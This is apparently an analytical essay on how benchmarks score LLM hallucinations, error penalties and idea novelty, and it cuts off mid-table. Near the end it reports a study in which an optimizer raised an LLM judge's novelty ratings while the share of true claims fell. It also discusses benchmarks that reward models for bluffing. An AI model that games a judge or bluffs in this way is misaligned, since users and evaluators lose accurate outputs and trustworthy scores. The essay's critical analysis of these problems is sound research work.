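Vectara's test measures whether a summary is faithful to a passage, and a summary can be unfaithful without being false. R1's clear last place on the test and GPT-4o-mini's place near the top are therefore weaker support for the ranking at the accuracy setting than they seem. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* includes an example about a television show, *Weekly Idol*. R1's summary called the show South Korean, which is true but counted as a hallucination because the passage didn't mention it. In another summary, R1 wrote "cannabis" where the article had only "plants".

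To see how common such additions were, Vectara took 50 articles for which HHEM had passed one DeepSeek model's summary and failed the other's. Five people checked both summaries of each article and found hallucinations in 46 of R1's and 19 of V3's. The hallucinations were benign in 33 of R1's summaries and 7 of V3's, meaning that world knowledge or common sense supported the addition and a reader would accept it. That leaves 13 summaries with more serious hallucinations for R1 and 12 for V3, so nearly all of R1's excess in this sample was benign. Vectara chose the articles because the two models' results differed, so these counts can't be turned into overall rates.

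The size of the gap also depends on the judge. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* also reports results from pairs of LLM judges, with hallucination rates of 3.1% to 4.4% for R1 and 2.0% to 3.0% for V3. R1 still did worse, but by little more than one percentage point instead of ten. LLM judges tend to overlook additions that happen to be true. A plain LLM judge agreed with the human annotators on only 14% of R1's summaries, compared with 88% for HHEM.

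HHEM has its own weaknesses. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Vectara, tested an open version of it on four sets of human-labelled summaries. Its balanced accuracy on whole summaries averaged 65.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They also compared the leaderboard's ranking of ten models with a ranking based on human labels, and the two disagreed on the order of 16 of the 45 pairs. The human labels covered only 75 articles, chosen because they were hard for detectors, so HHEM's usual performance is probably better.

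None of this clears R1. A hospital that wants summaries with nothing added to the patient's notes has good reason to avoid a model that adds things, even true ones. On a later and harder test by Vectara, with more than 7,700 articles, R1 still had a rate above 10%. (So did GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4, so this was not peculiar to R1.)

But the evidence for that is Vectara's rate, and the IH rate is a poor substitute for it. GPT-4o's IH rate is nearly twice Qwen2.5-14B's, but its Vectara rate is about a third as high. Someone who cares about faithfulness could add a direct measure of it to the score as a third component. Setting a low w1 instead counts every good idea as a sign of unfaithfulness, even for a model that summarizes perfectly.

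### A score that never penalizes good ideas

The simplest repair is to stop subtracting IH in the second part of the formula:

Repaired score = w1 × IH + w2 × (1 − DH)

Now w2 multiplies the share of answers without a defect, which is much closer to what "accuracy" usually means. With w1 at 0.1, R1 comes first with a score of 0.942, followed by GPT-4o at 0.898 and Qwen2.5-72B at 0.893. GPT-4o-mini, which ranked first under the original formula, drops to fifth with 0.858.

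Apart from a constant, the repaired score has the form a × IH − b × DH, where a is the reward for an intelligent hallucination and b is the penalty for a defective one. R1 has the highest IH rate and the lowest DH rate, so it ranks first of the six models for any positive values of a and b. The reversal in the published ranking comes entirely from the change of sign.

The weights still matter for some of the other models. In 12 of the 15 possible pairs, one model is better on both rates, but the order of the other three pairs depends on the weights. One of the three is DeepSeek-V3 against GPT-4o. In 1,000 answers, V3 gave 134 intelligent hallucinations to GPT-4o's 96, and 32 defective answers to GPT-4o's 13. That is 38 more intelligent hallucinations and 19 more defective answers, so the two models tie if a defective answer subtracts twice as much as an intelligent hallucination adds. If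 it subtracts more than that, GPT-4o scores higher, and if it subtracts less, V3 does.

The original formula uses this exchange rate by default. At a w1 of 0.6, an intelligent hallucination adds 0.2 points and a defect subtracts 0.4, so both models score 0.414. Yang and colleagues chose 0.6 to put intelligent hallucinations first while keeping the output accurate. Many other weights would fit that aim, so the tie is presumably a coincidence, but the default can't separate the two models with the most meaningful trade-off in the table.

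The other pairs whose order depends on the weights are V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, which tie when one defect offsets 3.6 intelligent hallucinations, and the two weakest models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, which tie when one defect offsets about 0.6.

The original formula can express any of these exchange rates, but only with a w1 between 0.5 and 1:

| w1 | Cost of one defect, in intelligent hallucinations |
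|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.55 | 4.5 |
| 0.51 | 24.5 |
| 0.5 | Only defects count |
| Below 0.5 | Intelligent hallucinations lose points |

The setting for innovation is therefore very lenient, since one good idea makes up for eight defective answers. A user who thinks one defect cancels out ten good ideas needs a w1 of about 0.52, and a user who cares only about defects needs exactly 0.5. Few people would guess either number from the description of w1 as the weight on intelligent hallucinations. Someone who reasonably assumed that caring more about accuracy means setting w1 near zero would get a different ranking from the one they wanted.

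The highest possible score is whichever of the two weights is larger, so it is 0.9 at two of the settings and 0.6 at the default. R1's 0.500 at the default is 83% of the maximum, while its 0.520 at the innovation setting is 58%. The chart shows the three settings side by side, but the heights of the bars can't be compared between settings.

### How precise the rates are

R1 gave 12 defective answers in 1,000, one fewer than GPT-4o's 13. If the answers were independent, R1's true defect rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.1%, and GPT-4o's from 0.8% to 2.2%. Qwen2.5-72B, with 17 defects, can't be distinguished from either of them. The real ranges are probably somewhat wider, because ten answers to the same question tend to share faults.

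So R1 may not have the lowest defect rate. That weakens the claim of dominance but hardly affects the ranking. Suppose R1's true rate were 2.1% and GPT-4o's 0.8%, the ends of the two ranges least favourable to R1. R1 would still have 43 percentage points more intelligent hallucinations, and it would stay ahead unless a defect were weighted more than about 33 times as heavily as an intelligent hallucination. These rates also show no sign that R1 is less precise than GPT-4o, which still undercuts the explanation that R1 falls because it lacks precision.

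Yang and colleagues tested the differences in IH rates for significance, but they report no such test for the DH rates or the IFS. For each pair of models, they took the difference in IH rate on every task, randomly flipped the signs 10,000 times, and counted how often this produced a gap as large as the real one. The difference was significant at the 5% level for every pair, and at the 1% level for most.

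The exchange rate of two between V3 and GPT-4o is uncertain. The gap in defects, 32 against 13, is probably real. But the 3.8-point gap in IH has a standard error of 1.6 points, and the 1.9-point gap in DH has a standard error of 0.7 by a rough calculation. Moving each gap by one standard error puts the break-even point anywhere from about 0.9 to more than 4 intelligent hallucinations per defect. A user whose own exchange rate lies in that range has no firm basis for choosing between the two models.

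R1's lead in intelligent hallucinations is certainly not due to chance, but the cut-off exaggerates it. R1 averaged 3.50 out of 5 for originality and 3.63 for value, while V3 averaged 2.93 and 3.22. These gaps are only about half a mark, yet R1 has almost four times as many intelligent hallucinations, because an answer must score at least 4 on both to count. Slightly stricter judges could cut R1's rate sharply. R1 would probably still lead, but any exchange rate between good ideas and defects depends on how many answers pass the cut-off.

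### Lowering the temperature

Yang and colleagues also ran five of the models at a temperature of 0.4 instead of 1.0, which makes them choose improbable tokens less often. (Users can't change R1's temperature.) Both rates fell in all five models.

| Model | IH, 1.0 → 0.4 | DH, 1.0 → 0.4 | IFS at w1 = 0.6, 1.0 → 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% → 12.4% | 3.2% → 1.4% | 0.414 → 0.419 |
| GPT-4o | 9.6% → 7.1% | 1.3% → 0.6% | 0.414 → 0.412 |
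| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.0% → 6.6% | 1.7% → 0.9% | 0.409 → 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.2% → 4.7% | 8.7% → 7.9% | 0.376 → 0.378 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.9% → 2.2% | 5.0% → 4.5% | 0.386 → 0.386 |

The scores in the table are recalculated because two of the published ones don't fit the formula. For the Qwen models at temperature 0.4, the paper prints 37.40% and 40.85%, but applying the formula to the rates gives 37.78% and 40.96%. The differences are tiny, but both models score slightly worse at the lower temperature with the printed values and slightly better with the correct ones.

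Yang and colleagues conclude from the stable scores that temperature doesn't alter the overall balance between innovation and factuality. This is only true at their default weight, where the effects of fewer ideas and fewer defects roughly cancel out. Lowering the temperature reduces every model's score at a w1 of 0.9 and raises every model's score at 0.1. The stable scores also don't reflect the large drop in V3's defects, which fell by more than half.

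The trade-off between V3 and GPT-4o depends a good deal on temperature, which users can easily change. At a temperature of 0.4, V3 had 12.4% intelligent and 1.4% defective hallucinations. GPT-4o had 9.6% and 1.3% at its original setting of 1.0. A user who turned V3 down to 0.4 would get 28 more intelligent hallucinations per 1,000 answers than from GPT-4o, and about one more defective one. If both models run at 0.4, the break-even point rises from 2 intelligent hallucinations per defective one to between 6 and 7.

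### Changing the prompt

The benchmark also compares the strict prompt with three alternatives. One, which adds an instruction to think step by step, lowered the defect rate of all six models (for example, from 8.7% to 5.2% for Qwen2.5-14B). Its effect on good ideas varied. V3's IH rate rose from 13.4% to 17.0%, R1's stayed the same, and the other four models' rates fell slightly.

The second alternative supplies a short background text on the principle and tells the model to rely mainly on it. This lowered both rates in all six models. GPT-4o's defects fell from 13 in 1,000 to 1, while its IH rate fell from 9.6% to 7.9%. Whether these changes raise the score depends on the weights. At the default weights, the score rises for three models and falls for the other three.

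The last alternative, the relaxed prompt, drops the requirements for feasibility and logical rigour but still asks for novel and valuable ideas without unsupported speculation. All six models gave more intelligent hallucinations and fewer defective ones with this prompt, although one might expect it to increase both. Some of the individual changes, such as the fall from 17 defects to 12 for Qwen2.5-72B, are small enough to be chance, but chance is unlikely to have moved all six models in the same direction.

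| Model | IH, strict → relaxed | DH, strict → relaxed | IFS at w1 = 0.1, strict → relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6% → 71.1% | 1.2% → 0.3% | 0.468 → 0.329 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% → 22.2% | 3.2% → 2.1% | 0.764 → 0.704 |
| GPT-4o | 9.6% → 18.6% | 1.3% → 0.5% | 0.812 → 0.747 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.0% → 10.4% | 1.7% → 1.2% | 0.821 → 0.806 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.2% → 6.3% | 8.7% → 4.5% | 0.780 → 0.809 |
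| GPT-4o-mini | 2.9% → 8.3% | 5.0% → 2.6% | 0.832 → 0.810 |

The last column, also calculated from the published rates, is the clearest evidence against the formula at low novelty weights. Every model improved on both rates, but five of the six scores fell at the accuracy setting. R1 cut its defects by three-quarters, yet its score fell by 0.139 points. Only Qwen2.5-14B's score rose, because the model removed many defects and added few good ideas. A developer who used this setting to choose a prompt for accuracy would pick the strict prompt for GPT-4o, even though that prompt produced more than twice as many defective answers.

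The relaxed prompt lowered the average feasibility mark in all six models, from 3.75 to 3.57 for R1 and from 3.86 to 3.73 for GPT-4o. The IFS does not capture this drop because feasibility affects the score only through the minimum mark of 3 for an intelligent hallucination. An idea that would work only under special assumptions therefore counts as much as one that a company could build now. The strict prompt may be better for a user who needs ideas that are ready to build.

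## Setting the penalty for errors where accuracy is critical

The accuracy setting of HIC-Bench's score reduces the credit for good ideas, but users who prioritize accuracy need a larger penalty for errors. They already have to decide how sure a model should be before it answers, and they can calculate the penalty from that decision.

### From a confidence threshold to a penalty

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. They argue that this encourages models to bluff. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

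Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is exactly 0 when p equals t, and it rises with p. Answering therefore beats abstaining when the model's confidence is above t, and abstaining is better when it is below. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3, and 90% gives 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but that belongs to a threshold of two-thirds.)

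The threshold depends on the loss from a wrong answer and the saving from a right one. Suppose a law clerk asks a model for a filing deadline. A right answer saves the clerk the 10 minutes it would take to look the deadline up. If a wrong answer loses the firm an average of 90 minutes more than no answer would, the penalty is 90 / 10 = 9, and the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. If the deadline takes 30 minutes to look up and a wrong answer still loses 90 minutes, the penalty is 3 and the threshold is 75%.

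Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they think this is impractical because harm varies with the question, the application and the users. This variation is a serious problem for a public benchmark, but a smaller one for a firm that wants a model for a single job and needs only a rough ratio.

### How the penalty changes the order

Suppose model A gets 60 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40.

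| Confidence threshold | Penalty | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 33% | 0.5 | 45 | 45 |
| 50% | 1 | 30 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 | −30 | 20 |
| 90% | 9 | −210 | −40 |

A attempts 30 more questions than B and gets 10 more right and 20 more wrong. A therefore scores higher on plain accuracy, but B scores higher once the penalty for each wrong answer exceeds 0.5. Only a third of A's extra attempts succeed, so they are worth making only if the threshold for answering is below a third.

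The last two rows may underrate A. Its 30 errors come from a single run, and it might have abstained far more often if its prompt had included the 9-point penalty for a wrong answer. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold included in the instructions. One model may then be the best at every threshold, and even a somewhat arbitrary choice of threshold still gives an objective test. If the threshold is hidden, the ranking depends partly on which model's usual tendency to abstain happens to suit the penalty. Testing a model at several stated thresholds also shows whether it can adapt, because it should make fewer errors as the threshold rises.

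Some exams for people, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers, with the rule printed in the instructions.

### AA-Omniscience

The best-known test of this kind for language models is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if confident. Another model grades each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. For one question, the models must give the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so 25 is partly right and 28.0 is wrong.

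The score, called the Omniscience Index, is:

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The penalty is therefore 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Partly right answers and abstentions both count as 0. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that the model did not get right. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have abstained.

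The table shows four models from the first results, from November 2025. The figures for wrong answers and most of the scores are calculated from the published rates, so they are approximate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at a penalty of 1 | Score at a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | −10 | −109 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 0 | −78 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 | −58 |
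| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 | −50 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy of the 36 models tested, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index. A penalty of about 0.2 was enough to put it ahead of GPT-5, and about 0.4 put it ahead of Grok 4. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 and still had a higher index. At a penalty of 3, it would have come first of these four, though with a score well below zero. The leader varied by field, and three companies each had a model that led at least one of the six fields. A law firm should therefore look at the results for law before the overall index.

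In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the questions that had become too easy or were already public, which lowered scores by an average of 2 points. In the latest standings, published in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, different models again rank first on net score and accuracy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Carbon's published net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and just under 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1 answered 22% incorrectly.

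Carbon overtakes Fable 5.1 once the penalty passes about 0.54, which corresponds to a threshold of roughly 35%. On this evidence, Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right one does good. However, only selected users had access to Carbon when it launched in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

These standings may already be out of date. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 held the top two places on the company's general index by 18 November. The two measures also sometimes agree. In an earlier snapshot from 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranked Claude Fable 5 first on both, with 65% accuracy and an index of 43.

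Kalai and colleagues want error penalties in the mainstream tests, because a few specialist hallucination tests can't outweigh all the others that reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has partly done this by including AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests. But the index uses a different rule, in which accuracy counts for 10% of the index and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%, according to its published methodology.

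This rule can lower a model's score when it answers more questions correctly and makes no more errors. Suppose a model gets 68 questions right and 22 wrong and abstains on 10, which is close to Fable 5.1's result. It gets 6.8 points for accuracy and 1.6 for avoiding hallucination, or 8.4 in total. If it answered those 10 questions correctly instead of abstaining, it would get 7.8 points for accuracy but none for avoiding hallucination, because every question it didn't get right would be a wrong answer rather than an abstention. Its total would fall by about half a point, while its net score, which divides by all the questions, would rise from 46 to 56.

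### Errors that do more harm than others

All of these scores treat every wrong answer as equally bad. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not distinguish between errors of different sizes.

Suppose one system makes ten minor errors in a batch of medical summaries, and another makes three major errors and one minor one. The second system does better on a plain count of errors. If a major error counts as five minor ones, the second system's total becomes 3 × 5 + 1 = 16, and the first system does better with 10. The two tie at a weight of 3, so a user only needs to decide whether a major error is more than three times as bad as a minor one.

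Researchers in several fields already sort errors by severity. Reiter cites a study by Moramarco and colleagues that separates critical from non-critical errors in consultation notes, a study that sorts errors in tourism texts into three levels of business impact, and MQM, a translation evaluation method that classes errors as major, minor or neutral. These labels rank errors, but a scorer still has to decide how many minor errors equal one major error.

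Reiter would also count true but misleading statements as errors. One basketball report described a player leading the Grizzlies, then added that Isaiah Thomas scored 15 points. Thomas did score them, but for the other team. A checker that checks each statement separately would miss this, although a misleading statement misinforms the reader as much as a false one.

Even in medicine, a benchmark may not weight errors by harm. *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,695 test cases based on realistic medical conversations and case reports, with traps designed to make models hallucinate. In one, a patient has severe chest pain and is sweating, an earlier reply has blamed stress, and the patient now asks how best to rest. In another, the question about a cancer patient refers to a "CRHI", a tumour index that doesn't exist. Each case has its own list of criteria, and 60 physicians checked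 all 20,288 of them. The hallucination rate is the share of criteria that a model fails, so every failure counts equally. On these trap questions, the rate ranged from 29.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 59.0% for the worst model.

The criteria reflect the physicians' judgment of what is dangerous. For the chest pain case, the draft required only advice to see a doctor if the symptoms persisted, while the corrected version requires the model to urge emergency care for a possible heart attack. But the rate counts all criteria equally, so a model that fails to urge emergency care is penalized no more than one that omits kidney function from its answer about the made-up index. A hospital could reuse the same cases and give the first failure a much larger weight, or report it separately.

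The penalty can also reflect how severe the errors are. If one wrong answer in ten does 50 points of harm and the other nine do 1 point each, the average penalty is 5.9 and the threshold is about 86%. Applying that average to every model would penalize models with milder errors too heavily, so it is better to grade each model's errors by severity. But major errors are rare, which makes their rate hard to measure. Three major errors in 100 summaries are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%.

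Grading caution raises the same problem as grading harm. *Score Calculation*, from the German infection research centre Helmholtz HZI, describes a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names. A model gets 3 points for refusing or answering "not available", 2 for claiming limited knowledge of the species, 1 for intermediate knowledge and 0 for extensive knowledge. The final score is the average.

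These points are weights, though they look like a neutral record of the answers. Suppose one model claims limited knowledge of all 200 species, while another refuses 130 times and claims extensive knowledge of the other 70. The first scores 2.00 and the second 1.95. If a claim of limited knowledge earned 1.5 points instead of 2, the first model would score 1.50 and rank below the second. Either value is defensible, because claiming limited knowledge of a species that doesn't exist is still false, but it warns the reader not to rely on the answer.

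The published results also depend heavily on whether the limited answers count as hallucinations. The models' hallucination rates range from 0% to about 65% if they don't count, and from roughly 0.5% to 92% if they do.

### Whether heavy penalties reward refusal

A common objection to error penalties is that a model can do well by refusing to answer. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that abstained on every question would score 0 on their index, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models in 2025. The most cautious real model still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. The leader now scores 54, so a score of 0 is also much less impressive than it was.

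A larger penalty brings the problem back. At a penalty of 9, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 18, but Claude Fable 5.1 would score about −130, far below a model that never answers. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, this result is correct, and a user with questions this hard would be better off without Fable 5.1's answers. But Artificial Analysis chooses hard questions, and most users ask easier ones. Fable 5.1 might also have abstained more often if its instructions had stated a penalty of 9.

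The objection is stronger against scores that measure only caution. In the earlier 2026 snapshot from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. It must have abstained or given a partly right answer on almost every question it couldn't get right. That is good behaviour, but it doesn't make the model a useful source of facts. The invented-species test has the same weakness, because a model that refuses every time gets a perfect 3, even if it would also refuse to discuss real species. In the Intelligence Index, a model that never answers would get the full 5 points for avoiding hallucination, slightly more than the 4.9 points for a model that answers everything and gets 49% right.

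Heavy penalties can also go wrong by ignoring the harm an abstention can do. A nurse on a night shift who gets no answer may have to wake a doctor. The clerk's penalty already allows for this, since it compares each outcome with getting no answer. Someone who considers only how bad an error would be will set the penalty too high. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and an abstention loses half a point, the model should answer when it is more than 62.5% sure. Without the half-point deduction, the threshold would be 75%, and the nurse would wake the doctor more often than necessary.

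### A maximum error rate instead of a penalty

Some users can't say how many right answers make up for a wrong one, but they know how many wrong answers they could tolerate. They can set a maximum error rate, exclude the models above it, and choose the remaining model with the most right answers. This works like an accuracy floor, except that abstentions don't count against a model. Model A wins if the maximum is 30 errors per 100 questions, and model B wins if it is 10. If it is 5, neither qualifies. A model that always abstains meets any maximum, but it ranks last among the models that qualify because it has no right answers.

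The rule must specify whether the error rate is a share of all questions or only of the answers given. B is wrong on 10% of the questions but in 17% of its answers, because it answers only 60 questions. Leaving partly right answers aside, Carbon is wrong on about 5% of questions and in 7% of its answers, and Fable 5.1 is wrong on 22% of questions and in 24% of its answers. The share of answers matters more to someone who will act on whatever answer the model gives.

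A maximum error rate is also different from a confidence threshold. A model that answers only when its confidence is at least 90% will usually be wrong in fewer than 10% of its answers, because its confidence in most of them is above 90%. If a model's confidence matches its accuracy and is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, a threshold of 90% gives an error rate of 5%, and a threshold of 80% gives an error rate of 10%. These thresholds correspond to penalties of 9 and 4, so a user who wants at most one wrong answer in ten would lose many useful answers by choosing a penalty of 9 instead of 4.

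A very low maximum error rate is hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 questions answered without error. For 0.1%, it takes about 3,000, the number in the current version of AA-Omniscience. The questions must also resemble those users will ask, because a model can have a high error rate on difficult questions and a low one in everyday use.

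The other drawback is the sharp cut-off. If the maximum error rate is 5%, a model that gets 4.9% of questions wrong and 40% right qualifies, but one that gets 5.1% wrong and 90% right does not. Few users would want that unless each error were disastrous. Setting a maximum for major errors and a penalty for minor ones therefore seems sensible.

In Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test run by Artificial Analysis, models prepare documents for 120 tasks. One material hallucination reduces the score for a task to zero, even if the document meets every other requirement. Smaller errors don't trigger the rule, so the judges effectively weight errors by severity when they decide what counts as material. The rule doesn't limit how often a model can fail this way. A model could have a material hallucination in a fifth of its documents and still rank first if the rest were good enough, so a law firm with a maximum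 error rate would need to see the model's hallucination rate as well as its score.

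## Setting the reward for novelty where new ideas are the aim

An error penalty reflects the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. People who want new ideas can test them before acting on them, so the right reward for novelty depends on the value of a good idea, the effort needed to check an idea, and the harm done by a flawed idea that passes the check.

### Value, checking and harm

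Suppose that in every 100 ideas, model A gives 20 good ones and 30 defective ones, and model B gives 12 good ones and 10 defective ones. The rest are harmless but useless. A good idea adds 10 points, and acting on a defective one subtracts 10. Checking subtracts 1 point per idea, catches 90% of the defective ideas and rejects none of the good ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 200 − 300 = −100 | 120 − 100 = 20 |
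| Check every idea | 200 − 30 − 100 = 70 | 120 − 10 − 100 = 10 |

Without a check, B scores 20 and A scores −100. With one, A leads by 70 to 10, because its extra good ideas add 80 points and only two more defective ideas get through than with B. Checking B's ideas isn't worthwhile, since it deducts 100 points and prevents only 90 points of harm. The user's choice is therefore between A with a check, at 70, and B without one, at 20.

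The general formula is:

Net value = V × good ideas − H × (1 − d) × defective ideas − c × ideas checked

If a good idea has value V, a defective one does harm H, and a check catches a share d of defective ideas, then each defective idea cancels out H × (1 − d) / V good ones. In the example, V and H are equal, so this is 1 without a check and 0.1 with a check that catches 90% of defective ideas. Model A produces 8 more good ideas than model B, but also 20 more defective ones. If both models' ideas go through the same check, A is ahead when each defective idea cancels out less than 8/20, or 0.4, of a good one. With V = H, the check must catch more than 60% of defective ideas.

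The weights in a composite score should match this exchange rate. In the innovation setting of the Intelligent-Fidelity Score, one good idea makes up for eight defective ones. This would suit a user with equal V and H whose check catches 87.5% of defects. A user with no check who relied on the same setting would choose A and lose 100 points.

The points deducted for checking an idea can change which model is the better choice, even though the deduction is the same for both. If each check deducts c points, A's total with checking is 170 − 100c, which is above B's 20 as long as c is less than 1.5. If c is higher, B without checking is the better choice. A's total also falls if the check rejects good ideas. With c at 1, rejecting 23% of them, the rate at which CREATE's fact-checker rejected true links, would lower A's total from 70 to 24.

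The calculation also assumes that every good idea adds the same value, but someone who can use only one gains nothing from a second. A batch of ten ideas from A has about an 89% chance of including a good one, compared with 72% for B. In a batch of 50, both chances are above 99%, so A's higher rate of good ideas no longer matters for that person.

### Whether rated novelty predicts value

Nobody knows how many of A's ideas are good until someone has tried them. Suppose 20 ideas look good but only 10 work. A's total with a check then falls from 70 to −30. At least 15 of the 20 must work for A to match B's 20 points.

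Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared untested research ideas from people and from an LLM. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each for a study of prompting methods, on topics such as bias, coding and factuality. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them. Si and colleagues took 49 of its top ideas, with the same mix of topics as the human ideas, and had an LLM rewrite both sets in one style.

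Seventy-nine experts then reviewed the ideas without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but both differences could be due to chance. Most of the human authors had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of their own ideas.

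The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their novelty scores (0.73) and hardly at all with their feasibility scores (0.10). The reviewers also often disagreed with each other. Si and colleagues split them into two groups and tested how well one group's scores separated the other's best and worst ideas. Agreement was 56%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics. They spent about 100 hours each on average, were not allowed to change the core method, and wrote a short paper on the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

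| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, which erased the AI ideas' lead. The AI ideas also ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, those final gaps could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

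One reason for the drop is that the first reviewers often assumed a method would work, while the later ones could see whether it had. The researchers also replaced the human-rater studies in six of the AI ideas with automatic scoring to save time and money, but leaving those six out didn't change the result.

*IdeaScientist* (2026) objects that such tests mix the quality of an idea with the skill of the person who carries it out. A difference in skill is unlikely to explain the gap here, because reviewers gave the code for the two groups the same average score. But the ideas came from a 2024 model and covered only prompting methods, so newer models may do better.

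*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) scored ideas against later publications instead of testing them with experiments. An LLM wrote 100 ideas based on papers from before June 2023, and 100 more from topic names alone. An idea scored well if it resembled an AI paper from the next 30 months that was cited often or appeared at a top conference. Among the ideas based on papers, those an LLM judge rated more novel tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.29. The other 100 ideas showed no reliable relationship between rated novelty and score.

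This is weak evidence against novelty. An idea that nobody took up scored zero, and the most unusual ideas are probably the least likely to resemble later papers. Jiang acknowledges this bias. The model's training data also ran to December 2023, so it may have included some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate. One high-scoring idea matched an August 2023 paper on a method called IP-Adapter. LLM judges of novelty are unreliable too, and *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that their scores diverge considerably from experts' scores.

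Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, avoided these problems by choosing a subject where they could check every claim exactly. They used two tables of how well thousands of neural network designs and settings performed. Models had to propose patterns in the tables, for example that a certain change to a network helps more when another part is missing. An automated optimizer then revised the instructions and steps the models used to make proposals.

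In one version, the optimizer's goal was to raise an LLM judge's ratings for novelty and quality. The ratings went up, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%, depending on the model and table. The revised instructions banned the two types of claim that were most often true, on the grounds that they were obvious to experts.

In another version, the optimizer was set to increase the number of true claims that other LLMs had rated unlikely. It produced a procedure in which the model drafts 30 claims and then selects 10. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one table, the number of true but unexpected claims rose from 3.5 to 5.2 out of 10, and the share of all claims that were true rose from 79% to 83%.

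Each procedure came from a single run of the optimizer, and the second one's gain depended heavily on about ten recurring claims. Still, the comparison suggests that a score should reward novelty only in ideas that pass a check. If a score rewards apparent novelty instead, developers can raise it by making their models less accurate.

### Hallucinated descriptions in drug discovery

Some researchers argue that false statements can be useful in themselves. As evidence, Chen and Wang cite *Can Hallucinations Help?* (Yuan, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a drug discovery study in which seven LLMs answered yes-or-no questions about molecules, such as whether a molecule can stop HIV from replicating. The prompt gave the molecule's structure as a string of characters. In some runs it also included an LLM's description of the molecule, which usually contained many errors.

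The models were rating molecules for a given property, not inventing drugs, and the researchers already knew the answers. The score, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a model rates a random molecule with the property above a random one without it, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows averages over five sets of molecules.

| Model | Structure only | With GPT-4o's description | With facts from PubChem |
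|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.2% | 52.3% | 60.7% |
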